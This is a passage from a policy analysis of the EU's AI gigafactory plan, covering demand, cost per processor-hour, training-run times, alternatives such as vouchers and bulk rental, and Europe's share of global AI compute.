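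Science|Business presented the note as one of three new reports criticising the EU's AI strategy, including the gigafactories, but Kemp never mentions the gigafactories and presents no new data. Kemp's main worry also looks less justified now, because language models improved quickly during 2026, including in mathematics and logic, where Kemp thought they might be reaching their limits. The Commission replied at the time that it was "not only investing in generative AI" and cited a European competition for AI that understands the physical world. The first stage of that competition was worth €6 million, compared with €20 billion for the gigafactory plan.

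Kemp's other argument, which has held up better, is that a system for one field can be more reliable and efficient than a general one, because its designers can build in what scientists already know. The example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which led to a Nobel Prize. DeepMind trained the final model in about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, roughly the computing power of ten H100s. The earlier experiments used far more computing power, but nowhere near as much as a gigafactory would provide.

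Maydell's proposal to develop AI for European industry, with batteries as her example, is similar. Researchers use AI to predict how new battery materials will behave, so they don't have to make and test every candidate. Much of the computing goes into producing the training data, because each example requires a quantum-mechanical simulation of a group of atoms. Open Molecules 2025, a public collection of such simulations that includes battery electrolytes, took about six billion core hours on ordinary processors rather than GPUs. Battery research can therefore use a lot of computing power, but much of it is the kind that EuroHPC's scientific supercomputers already provide.

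Specialised industrial models may still grow as general ones did, and a laboratory that uses language models to plan and analyse its experiments will need a lot of inference. But the known examples of industrial AI fit inside a large AI Factory, so industry could fill a gigafactory only if many users shared it.

In *En dansk gigafabrik til kunstig intelligens?*, a research brief for Denmark's national centre for AI in society, the Copenhagen researchers Bro and Søgaard (2026) turned these choices into three types of gigafactory. The "unicorn" has a few large customers who train frontier models. The "workhorse" has many small customers, including public offices, who mostly run finished models. The "centaur" lies in between. They wrote that only demand for frontier training could justify a unicorn, and that the other two might benefit more of Danish society. Bro said in the University of Copenhagen's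 *AI gigafactories require political decisions* (2026) that demand for running models was "far greater than for training". That is plausible, but the brief does not measure it. The brief also says that the value of AI to small companies and public offices, the workhorse's main customers, is still uncertain.

CEPS's *The EU’s (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025) warns that remote places with cheap, clean power may be unsuitable for inference, because users need a centre nearby to get quick answers. For most uses this is a minor problem. A signal in optical fibre takes about 35 milliseconds to travel the 3,500 kilometres from northern Sweden to Madrid and the same distance back, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to write its answer. The delay would matter more for controlling a robot. The commentary's stronger point is that a gigafactory's size gives it no natural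 advantage for inference.

### Whether supply would create demand

If Europe has few large AI developers because compute is hard to get, counting them only measures the problem the gigafactories are meant to solve. Hess and Sieker report that the Commission considers compute the decisive shortage. Renda and Kyosovska partly agree, because European start-ups and researchers usually have to rely on foreign cloud companies or negotiate time on public machines built for other purposes. Public supercomputers can also lead to models that might not otherwise exist, such as BLOOM and Apertus.

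Demand for the gigafactories depends on whether a lack of computing power is holding European developers back. Hess and Sieker name two other causes, limited access to data and a shortage of talent. In the survey they cite, 57% of the world's top AI researchers worked in the United States, and 16% in Britain, France and Germany combined. A start-up with money can already rent thousands of GPUs from a neocloud, so another large centre would help it only if it were cheaper, easier to use or legally safer. At the Amsterdam roundtable, described in *The AI Gigafactory*, Anushka Mittal doubted that many start-ups wanted to develop foundation models, the large general models on which others build. Leevi Saari thought engineers would care more about efficiency and ease of use than about sovereignty. These are the opinions of a few experts and are not based on a survey of companies, but they suggest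 that cheap processors alone would not be enough.

The same essay discusses a remedy in which the EU would pool the needs of laboratories and start-ups and buy on their behalf. This would give a gigafactory a large, steady customer, but much of the money would still go to the foreign suppliers on which the EU wants to depend less.

Like the Commission, private companies are betting that demand for computing power will grow. Hess and Sieker list plans by the French company Sesterce for two sites in eastern France, each with 500,000 H100-equivalents by 2030. Each site would match all five gigafactories combined, as Hess and Sieker define them. If demand grows as fast as Sesterce hopes, a gigafactory should find customers too, but private centres might have served those customers anyway. If demand grows more slowly, competition will push down prices and a gigafactory could struggle to cover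 its running costs. The case for public support is strongest if demand grows and private companies fail to build enough, or build only for customers who can pay the most.

A centre that opens before its users exist also loses value as its chips age. Bro and Søgaard put chips at two-thirds of a data centre's cost and write that operators typically replace them every two or three years. A new AI company can need that long to hire a team and find customers. If a gigafactory took two years to fill, many of its first chips would be near the end of their useful life by then. Adding chips in stages, as customers sign up, would reduce the loss, but it would also delay the very large single machine that frontier training requires.

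The Commission's case would be stronger if small companies used up their free hours at the AI Factories and then paid for more, or if new developers chose Europe because compute was available there. It would be weaker if companies left hours unused or stopped once they had to pay. Use of free hours alone is a poor guide to demand, because many people accept free things they would never buy. Before construction, the most useful evidence would be signed customer commitments that state a number of hours and a price. Hess and Sieker wanted every bid to include evidence of this kind, such as letters of intent, although these usually do not oblige anyone to pay.

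## How much model training the money could buy

Public prices allow a rough estimate of what a customer would pay for each hour it commits to in a gigafactory. This estimate is a better test of the charge that the plan is inefficient than the €20 billion total, which doesn't show whether the computing is cheap or whether chips sit idle.

### The cost of a useful processor-hour

A reasonable measure of a centre's efficiency is its cost per useful processor-hour: everything the centre costs in a year, divided by the hours in which its chips do work that somebody wants. For a single chip, with 8,760 hours in a year, the formula is:

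cost per useful hour = (yearly capital cost + yearly running costs) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation)

An idle chip uses less electricity than a busy one, but its owner paid the same price for it, so an hour of a chip's work costs almost twice as much in a half-idle centre as in a fully used one. Failures also raise the cost, because in a large training run one broken chip can stop thousands of others, and the work done since the model was last saved is lost.

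The yearly capital cost depends on how long the equipment lasts and the interest rate. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* uses a capital recovery factor, which turns a purchase price into equal yearly payments, as a mortgage does. At 8% interest, a chip costs its owner about 25% of its price each year if it lasts five years, and about 39% if it lasts three. Public grants shift some of this cost from the owners to taxpayers but do not reduce it.

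### An example at 2026 prices

Nvidia sells its recent chips in racks of 72. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts the price of a GB300 rack at $6 million to $6.5 million and its power use at 132 to 140 kilowatts, so each chip costs about $87,000 and uses about 1.9 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that the building, cooling and electrical equipment add $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $26,000 per GB300, which brings the total to roughly $113,000 per chip.

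At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, 40,000 GB300 chips and the building to house them would cost just under €4 billion. That is one centre's share if five centres split the €20 billion equally. Each GB300 trains models roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the centre would have the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, which is the size Hess and Sieker use to define a gigafactory. Von der Leyen had promised larger centres, with 100,000 latest-generation chips each. At 2026 prices, each of those would cost nearly €10 billion, so the €20 billion would pay for two centres instead of four or five.

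Epoch AI puts the cost of a gigawatt of total facility power at around $30 billion, while the manufacturer Foxconn expects up to $47 billion with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At those prices, AION's €10 billion would buy about 250 to 380 megawatts of equipped data centre, so the sum either covers only the early stages of its one-gigawatt project or leaves out most of the chips.

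Foxconn's yearly electricity bill of $1.3 billion for a gigawatt implies a price of about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for much of Europe. The estimate below uses that price and assumes that cooling adds a fifth to the servers' power use, and that staff, repairs and insurance cost 3% of the chips' price each year. It also assumes that the chips last five years, the building lasts 15, and the cost of capital is 8%. Each chip then costs about $30,400 a year, or $3.50 for every hour it is available. The chip itself accounts for more than two-thirds of that, and electricity for about a tenth.

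The table shows how the cost changes with the assumptions, to the nearest ten cents.

| Case | Per available hour | Per used hour, 90% full | Per used hour, 50% full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example as described | $3.50 | $3.90 | $6.90 |
| Chips last three years instead of five | $4.80 | $5.40 | $9.70 |
| Electricity at the US industrial price of 9.2 cents | $3.30 | $3.70 | $6.70 |
| Money costs 4% instead of 8% | $3.10 | $3.50 | $6.30 |
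| Older GB200 racks at 2025 prices | $2.30 | $2.60 | $4.60 |

The last row uses the broker Bernstein's figures, which *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports as $3.4 million for a GB200 rack and $2.5 million for its share of the site. The gap between that row and the first shows how much one year's prices can change the answer.

Cheap electricity matters less than the debate about locations suggests. In this example, paying the American price for electricity instead of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour saves about 4%, while raising utilisation from 80% to 90% saves 11%. Renda and Kyosovska had good reasons to want the centres where power is cheap and clean, but a site with expensive power and reliable customers would usually be the better investment. Public loans that halved financing costs would save about 10%.

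### Compared with renting the same hours

For comparison, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks posted prices at 75 providers, gives a median rental price of $5.45 an hour for the newest chips in November 2026. That group includes a gaming card as well as data-centre chips, so it is an imperfect match for the GB300. Two and a half H100s would cost a similar $5.90 an hour at the spring 2026 price reported in Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour*.

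The example centre costs about $1.2 billion a year to own and run. At 90% utilisation it delivers about 315 million hours, which would cost $1.7 billion to rent at Sarı's median. At 50% it delivers 175 million hours, which would cost about $955 million to rent, some $260 million less than the centre costs. Owning and renting cost the same at about 64% utilisation.

At the prices of late 2026, then, the charge of inefficiency holds for a half-empty gigafactory but not for a busy one. Large customers rarely pay posted prices, though, and if they got a quarter off, the centre would have to be 85% full to match the discounted rental price. But Data Gravity lists rental of the older GB200 from about $10.50 per chip-hour, and at that price even a half-empty gigafactory would be cheaper than renting.

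A gigafactory also has no special way to make computing cheap. It buys the same chips from the same supplier as a neocloud, and probably in smaller numbers than the biggest American buyers. In this example, it is cheaper than renting mostly because it avoids the rental companies' profit margin, which is high because chips are scarce. That advantage will disappear if the shortage ends.

### From chips to training runs

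Converting processor-hours into training time helps show whether Europe could train a strong model. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. A hundred thousand H100s therefore complete 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. An AI Factory with 25,000 H100s takes 116 days.

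Hess and Sieker put the H100's speed at up to 4,000 trillion operations a second, four times the figure above. That is a peak for less precise arithmetic under favourable conditions, which developers training at the usual 16-bit precision do not reach. Training at lower precision is becoming more common, though, so the estimate of 29 days may be somewhat too long.

A statement Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 gives these numbers more weight. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer and a co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally assumed higher figures. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, backslashN (2026) adds that the 10^26 figure includes the later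 stages of training, according to a clarification from Anthropic, and that many of the models took considerably fewer operations.

One gigafactory would therefore be large enough to train a strong model. It could have repeated the training of most of the year's Claude models in under a month each, and it could complete about 12 runs of 10^26 operations in a year if it did nothing else.

The statement is also awkward for the EU. The January 2026 regulation treated frontier models as too large for the AI Factories, but a factory with 25,000 chips could complete the same 10^26 operations in four months. That is slow, and the factory's other users would be shut out meanwhile, but a determined government could arrange it before any gigafactory opened.

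Such a run also costs much less than the building. Renting the roughly 69 million H100-hours it needs would cost around $163 million at $2.35 an hour. In the example centre, the run would cost about $107 million at 90% utilisation and $193 million at 50%. A developer would struggle to rent 100,000 connected chips for one month in a shortage, and short contracts for large machines cost extra. But a European company with a few hundred million euros could have bought a run of this size without waiting for the EU.

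The money would not necessarily buy a model as capable as Claude. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and Anthropic keeps much of what it has learned about training to itself. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the company believed it trained more efficiently than its rivals. A newcomer with the same chips but weaker methods would need more computing operations for the same result, or would end up with a worse model.

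### Larger models, experiments and inference

The exceptions to "most" are probably the largest models. The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic's strongest public line, might have needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and that a bigger model planned for 2027 might need 1.5 × 10^27. Nesov has no inside information, and the same comment lowers several of Nesov's earlier estimates. The guesses mainly help show where a gigafactory would start to be too slow.

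| Size of training run | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 12 days | 3 days |
| 10^26, the limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 116 days | 29 days |
| 3 × 10^26, Nesov's guess for Fable 5 | 11 months | 3 months |
| 1.5 × 10^27, Nesov's guess for a 2027 model | nearly 5 years | 14 months |

Fourteen months is too long for a company whose rivals release new models every few months. If Nesov is roughly right, a centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents that opens in 2028 could easily train models like those of 2026, but could train the leading models of 2028 only with difficulty. Better algorithms may again reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, but the leading companies tend to use the freed compute to train stronger models.

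The trend can pause, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI had found better returns in post-training, which follows a model's initial training on a huge collection of text. Until about September 2024, most developers of language models used a hundred times more computing power for the initial training than for post-training. OpenAI could not yet scale post-training to the size of GPT-4.5's training, and trying to do so on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have run into limits on time and computing power for experiments. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

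The size of a final training run understates what a developer needs, mainly because of the experiments that come before it. Researchers try many changes to the data, the model's design and the training method, and most of them fail. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a simple model in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where "compute" is what the researchers have for experiments. In this model, a laboratory with the same staff as a rival but a tenth of its experimental compute progresses about 35% as fast. The exponents are one forecaster's choice and have not been measured, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because researchers without enough chips cannot find out which of their ideas work.

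Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Josh You calculated from the company's accounts in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A training run of 10^26 operations at the rental price above would cost less than 2% of that. The rest paid for experiments, larger or failed runs, and above all answering customers' requests, though the total does not show how much went to each.

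Kaplan's statement does not prove that Europe needs few chips, because a laboratory needs compute for more than one training run. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. One gigafactory would give a European developer enough compute to train a strong model but too little to work the way Anthropic does, especially if the developer had to share the centre with hundreds of other customers.

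### What it costs to open in 2028 or later

The cost of a delay depends heavily on whether the chips have already arrived. If the example centre stood finished for a year without a grid connection, its owners would lose about $1 billion in capital costs, more than a fifth of what they paid for the site. Nearly nine-tenths of that loss would come from the chips. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates a smaller loss of over $500 million for a year's delay to a 100-megawatt American data centre, or more than 5% of its lifetime value. It also concludes that the time needed to get power affects the return more than energy prices or tax incentives do.

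Owners can avoid most of this loss by ordering the chips last. The building and electrical equipment make up less than a quarter of the cost in the example and keep their value much longer. The EU's repeated postponements have so far caused little of this loss because no one has yet bought chips for a gigafactory.

Waiting can even help if later chips do more for the same money, but that depends on whether they are used for training or inference. According to SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, an eight-chip H100 server with its networking and storage cost about $250,000, or $31,000 per chip. A GB300 costs about $35,000 for each H100's worth of training speed at 16-bit precision, so a buyer who waited for the newer model gained nothing on that measure. For inference, however, SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* finds that the best GB300 set-up produces about 17 times as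 much output per chip as the best H100 set-up at the same precision. An inference centre that opened with old chips would face competitors with far lower costs.

Owners of older equipment also get some of that improvement. In the same tests, better software alone raised the output of one B300 chip from roughly 1,000 to 14,000 tokens a second. A chip's value therefore depends partly on who runs it, and a public-private consortium new to the business may take longer to adopt such methods than an experienced cloud company.

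The claim that chips lose value quickly also needs qualifying, because H100 rental prices rose by about 40% between October 2025 and the following spring, although the chip was more than three years old. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to surging demand for Anthropic's models and for open models, and to newly funded laboratories. Sarı's index shows a more mixed pattern over two years. Hourly prices rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for 2020–2023 chips, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group.

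A centre that had opened in 2025 would thus have earned more from its chips than its owners expected, a cost of the delay that the critics rarely mention. A centre could still benefit in 2028 if the shortage lasts that long. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. But the industry is expanding supply in response. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

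If rental prices for new chips fell by 40%, as they did for the oldest group, renting one for an hour would cost about $3.30. The example centre would then lose money even at 90% utilisation. Its owners would be left with chips they had bought at shortage prices, while customers could rent elsewhere for less.

Delay also reduces how much a fixed number of chips would improve Europe's position. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continued, the record would grow 32-fold between von der Leyen's announcement and the start of 2028. A centre planned in 2025 to be among the largest in the world would be ordinary in size by the time it opened, unless its owners enlarged the plan.

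### One large site or several linked sites

Most of the case for a single huge centre rests on pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. Hess and Sieker note that developers usually pre-train a model at one site, but that reinforcement learning and inference, which can be equally demanding, can probably run across several.

The reason is the amount of data that has to move between sites. Two sites that share a pre-training run normally have to combine their corrections to the model after every batch, as the chips within one site do. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one set of corrections is two terabytes. A fast fibre connection of 400 gigabits a second takes 40 seconds to carry it, so if a batch takes about ten seconds to compute, the chips spend most of their time waiting. Forty such connections would cut the transfer to one second. Developers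 can also let each site work alone for many batches before combining the results, which greatly reduces traffic but may make the training less effective.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Many sites can produce attempts independently and send back only text and scores, which take up far less than two terabytes, but they occasionally need updated copies of the model.

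Kaplan's data show how much more important this stage has become. Anthropic measures the result of pre-training by how well the raw model predicts text. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost identical on that measure, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 on pre-training but scored lower on the index, with 137 against o3's 149. Anthropic tested the models with different settings, so small differences mean little. The pattern still weakens the argument that Europe needs all its chips in one place.

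Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that even the largest developers might need to link several sites for one training run if they attempted the very largest models. Linking sites would be harder for the EU's existing network than for one company with identical buildings, because the AI Factories belong to different hosts, reserve time for different users, and do not all use the same make of chip.

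AION's plan for several sites in France suits inference and reinforcement learning well. Its usefulness for pre-training will depend on the size of the largest site and the fibre links between sites, neither of which can be worked out from total megawatts. A consortium needs one big site if it wants to train frontier models, but if most of its customers will run finished models, it gains little from putting 100,000 chips in one place and takes on more risk with the grid connection.

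### Vouchers, bulk rental and larger AI Factories

The EU could also provide computing power without building new giant centres, most simply through vouchers that a start-up or laboratory could spend with any approved provider. The largest Fast Lane grant at the AI Factories, 50,000 GPU-hours, would cost about $118,000 at the H100 price of $2.35 per GPU-hour. A voucher scheme of €100 million a year could pay for nearly 1,000 such grants annually.

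Vouchers would largely avoid the problem of idle capacity, since the public would pay only for hours that people used. They could also start within months, and how they were spent would show what European developers want. But in a shortage, giving customers more money raises prices before it increases the supply of chips, and some companies would use vouchers for computing they would have bought anyway. Much of the money would go to American cloud companies unless the EU restricted the list of providers, and that restriction would raise the price.

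Bulk rental would address the lack of supply more directly. The EU could promise to rent a large number of chips for several years, and a European provider could borrow against that contract to build the capacity. At $2.35 an hour, the €4.12 billion of EU money that Open Future counts for the gigafactories would rent about 46,000 H100s around the clock for five years, a little under half the number of chips in one gigafactory. The hourly price might be lower for such a long contract. But the public would again carry the risk of idle chips, because it would owe the rent whether or not researchers and start-ups used the hours.

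This option is closer to the EU's plan than the critics' language suggests, because the tender that opened in July 2026 also relies on public purchases of computing time. The difference is whether those purchases have to support a new, very large site. If the public buyers mainly need inference and medium-sized training jobs, they could buy the same hours from several smaller centres and let more companies compete.

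Expanding the AI Factories would build on existing staff and support services. Adding 25,000 H100-equivalents to one of them would take 10,000 GB300s and cost about €1 billion with new buildings, or about €750 million if the site had spare room and power. The EU could add chips only where users were already waiting for them. But public computing centres buy slowly, and many sites lack the grid connection for a large extension.

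None of these options would give a European developer 100,000 connected chips for pre-training. Only a gigafactory or a very large private site would do that, and the extra cost is easiest to defend if a developer has already agreed to use the site. For everyone else, rented hours and a few larger AI Factories could provide much of the same computing before 2028, and the EU would lose less money if it misjudged demand.

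## How far the plan would narrow the gap with the US and China

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the first gigafactories open in 2028, they will probably add around half a percentage point to that share. The same chips would have made a much bigger difference in February 2025, when von der Leyen announced the plan. These estimates are rough because nobody has a full count of the world's AI chips.

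### How analysts count AI chips

One way to estimate the gap is to look for the data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, which Epoch AI has continued to update. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the listed computing power and China had 15%. But the list covers only 10% to 20% of the world total, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI*, and the missing machines are probably not spread evenly across countries. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same data, treats the Chinese figures as a minimum because China discloses so little about its computing centres.

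Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records, which include chips whose owners never announce them, with estimates of domestic production. It concludes that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States, about 10% to China and 18% to everyone else. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total.

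ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That would be about 14% of a world total of 20 million. A second ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese models require and got nearly the same number.

The size of the gap also depends on the unit of measurement. China has about 11% of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. These shares come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the data behind a fictional scenario that a group of AI policy writers published in June 2026. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic but not memory, so Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, scores poorly even though it is very good at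 inference.

Estimates of Europe's share agree more closely than the evidence justifies. The think tank Bruegel gives the EU about 5% and the United States about 78% in 2026, according to ECFR's *Tomorrow's market today* (2026), while Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe's Lagging AI Sector, Encourages Data Center Buildout* (2026) gives 5% and 75%. Europe 2031 also assumes 5%, but expects Europe to have only 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of that year and would have about 66 by the end at the group's estimate of current growth, 2.2-fold a year, which would make Europe's share about 3%. Some of these estimates also include Britain and Norway, which are not in the EU.

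### Capacity in Europe and capacity that Europeans control

A data centre in Europe may belong to an American company and serve American or Chinese customers. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and some of that capacity is in Europe. Kyosovska's *European AI gigafactories* cites an Oxford study that found American operators ran 87 AI computing hubs worldwide, Chinese operators 39 and European operators six. The study did not account for the size of the hubs.

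It is harder to trace who uses computing capacity than who owns it. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote in September 2026 that most of the data centres under construction in Europe were for American technology companies. His example was Nscale, a British neocloud that sells most of its capacity to American buyers, according to 冯 (2026) in *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*. The Chinese company Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was also in talks to lease at least 8,000 GPUs from a European data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

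The gigafactories would therefore increase the computing capacity that Europeans control by a larger percentage than the capacity on European soil. Public bodies would buy part of the computing hours for European users, and many of the likely owners are European. The difference is impossible to calculate because nobody has measured how much of Europe's 5% share belongs to Europeans today.

### What the gigafactories would add to Europe's share

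The 2026 tender calls for fewer chips than the original plan's 500,000 in its first phase, but more in its second. In the first phase, each of four medium-sized centres needs at least as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI Factory, and each of three large ones may have up to twice as many, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. If that AI Factory has 25,000 chips, the first phase comes to as many as 250,000. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the second phase requires at least 75,000 chips at each medium-sized centre and 100,000 at each large one, for a total of at least 600,000. Most of the money for that phase depends on an EU budget that governments have yet to agree on.

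The centres are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the tender deadline to 3 December 2026 for the large centres and 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized ones. EuroHPC JU expects the winners to start operating within 18 months of being selected.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 52 million at the end of 2026. From there, the table projects 325 million by the end of 2028 if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, or 208 million if it only doubles each year. The slower case allows for the chipmaking bottlenecks that Europe 2031 expects. The table counts a 2025 chip as 2.5 H100s and a 2028 chip as five, which is a guess.

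| Plan | Chips | Share of world capacity at the end of 2025 | At the end of 2028, slower growth | At the end of 2028, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tender, first phase | 250,000 | 3.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Original plan | 500,000 | 6.3% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Tender, second phase complete | 600,000 | 7.5% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

The last row overstates the tender's contribution, because the second phase will come later than 2028. If that phase were complete at the end of 2030, with chips twice as fast again, the centres would have 0.3% to 0.7% of the world's capacity.

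The original plan's 500,000 chips, if they were the newest available in 2025, would equal 1.25 million H100s. That would have been about a fifth of the world's total at the start of 2025, which was perhaps six million H100-equivalents. No one could have installed that many chips overnight, but the comparison helps explain why the plan sounded so ambitious. By the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom was shipping Google-designed chips equal to two million H100s in three months, more than the whole original plan.

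The effect could be smaller than the table suggests for two reasons. First, at the 2026 prices used earlier, the €30 billion that the Commission expects the tender to raise would pay for roughly 300,000 chips, half the minimum for the second phase. Second, the plan may fund projects that companies would have built anyway. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) notes that a planned Dutch site, the Volt AI Gigafactory, already appears in forecasts of European capacity and may also win EU support. In that case, public money would change who gets to use the chips but not how many Europe has.

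### Whether Europe's capacity would double

The Commission said that the gigafactories and the AI Factories together would more than double the EU's total AI computing capacity, according to Quartz. How far that would narrow the gap with the US and China depends on the EU's current capacity, which Quartz does not give.

If "total" means the public machines, the statement is easily true. Hess and Sieker put each AI Factory at up to 25,000 H100-equivalents, so the 19 together would have at most 475,000. The first phase of the gigafactories would add more than that, even with 2025 chips.

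If it means all AI chips in the EU, public and private, the first phase is probably not enough. A share of 3% to 5% at the end of 2026 would be about 1.6 to 2.6 million H100-equivalents. With 2028 chips, the first phase would add 1.25 million and the unfinished AI Factories would add a few hundred thousand more, enough to double only the lower figure. The second phase would add about three million, enough to double either figure.

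Europe would fall further behind even if it doubled its capacity. In the table's slower case, world capacity grows fourfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. If Europe started with 5% of the total and doubled its capacity, its share would fall to 2.5%.

Europe's AI data centre capacity will almost certainly more than double, because private companies are building much more than the EU is. Europe 2031 expects the continent to have almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, ten times the figure for the end of 2026. The 600,000 chips of the tender's second phase would use about 1.2 gigawatts at today's consumption, or 6% of the 2031 total. Despite the tenfold growth, Europe's share of world capacity would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall back to slightly above 5%.

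The 21-gigawatt forecast is far from certain. AI World, which used the same group's data in June 2026, puts France at 2.4 gigawatts, or 35% of the continent's capacity, by 2031, which implies a European total of about 7 gigawatts. The threefold difference suggests that the forecast depends heavily on which announcements forecasters include. Ten of the 101 projects AI World lists make up more than half of the planned capacity, so cancelling a few of those ten would change the forecast a lot.

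### Comparing the money on a like basis

The European and American sums in this debate cover different periods and count different things. ECFR, for example, writes that the EU is putting in about a third of what four American companies are spending in 2026. It compares the whole of InvestAI, most of it private money spread over several years, with a single year of American spending.

The table below shows each sum as a yearly average, at $1.15 to the euro and assuming that the European programmes run for five years. The company figures are Goldman Sachs forecasts from Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*.

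| Programme or companies | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gigafactory plan | $23 billion | 5 years | $4.6 billion |
| 2026 gigafactory tender | $35 billion | 5 years | $7 billion |
| InvestAI as a whole | $230 billion | 5 years | $46 billion |
| Stargate | $500 billion | 4 years | $125 billion |
| Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance | $102 billion | 2026 only | $102 billion |
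| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | $764 billion | 2026 only | $764 billion |

On this basis, the tender is less than 1% of what the five American companies spend in a year. They would spend the original €20 billion in 11 days. The comparison still exaggerates the gap somewhat, because these companies also spend on things other than AI and build outside the US. Microsoft's planned $10 billion data centre in Portugal, for example, counts as American spending but would add to Europe's capacity.

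Announced totals are a poor guide to what a company will spend. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate plan is shared with partners. Anthropic's $50 billion for American data centres is spread over several years, and it looks modest beside the nearly $10 billion the company now spends in a single quarter. The European total also includes promises. According to Open Future, the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion to the gigafactories.

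The comparison should also include private projects in Europe. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, is planning a large site in France. That site and Mistral's campus near Paris account for much of the country's planned capacity. Mistral's campus would eventually reach 1.5 gigawatts, a fifth the size of Stargate, according to Brussels Signal's *Europe’s unbreakable dependency on American AI* (2026). Stargate Norway, which Politico used as its benchmark for a gigafactory, is outside the EU, and its planned customer was OpenAI. Of these three projects, only Mistral's campus would clearly add to the capacity that European AI companies control.

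### Whether a shortage of compute explains the gap

China is a useful test. Measured in H100-equivalents inside the country, its share of the world's AI compute is close to Europe's, yet its best models are only months behind the American ones. Heffernan cites an estimate of about six and a half months from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute's analysts thought that the American advantage in training compute, roughly 16-fold, would by itself produce a lead of 13 months. Chinese companies recover about half of that by training on the answers of American models. In Europe, by contrast, only one of the 64 top large language models is European, writes Keynes, in *Where is Europe’s AI boom?*

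The test is imperfect because Chinese companies control most of the chips in China and rent others abroad, while much of Europe's capacity is for American customers. But it suggests that another percentage point of capacity probably wouldn't give Europe the AI companies it lacks.

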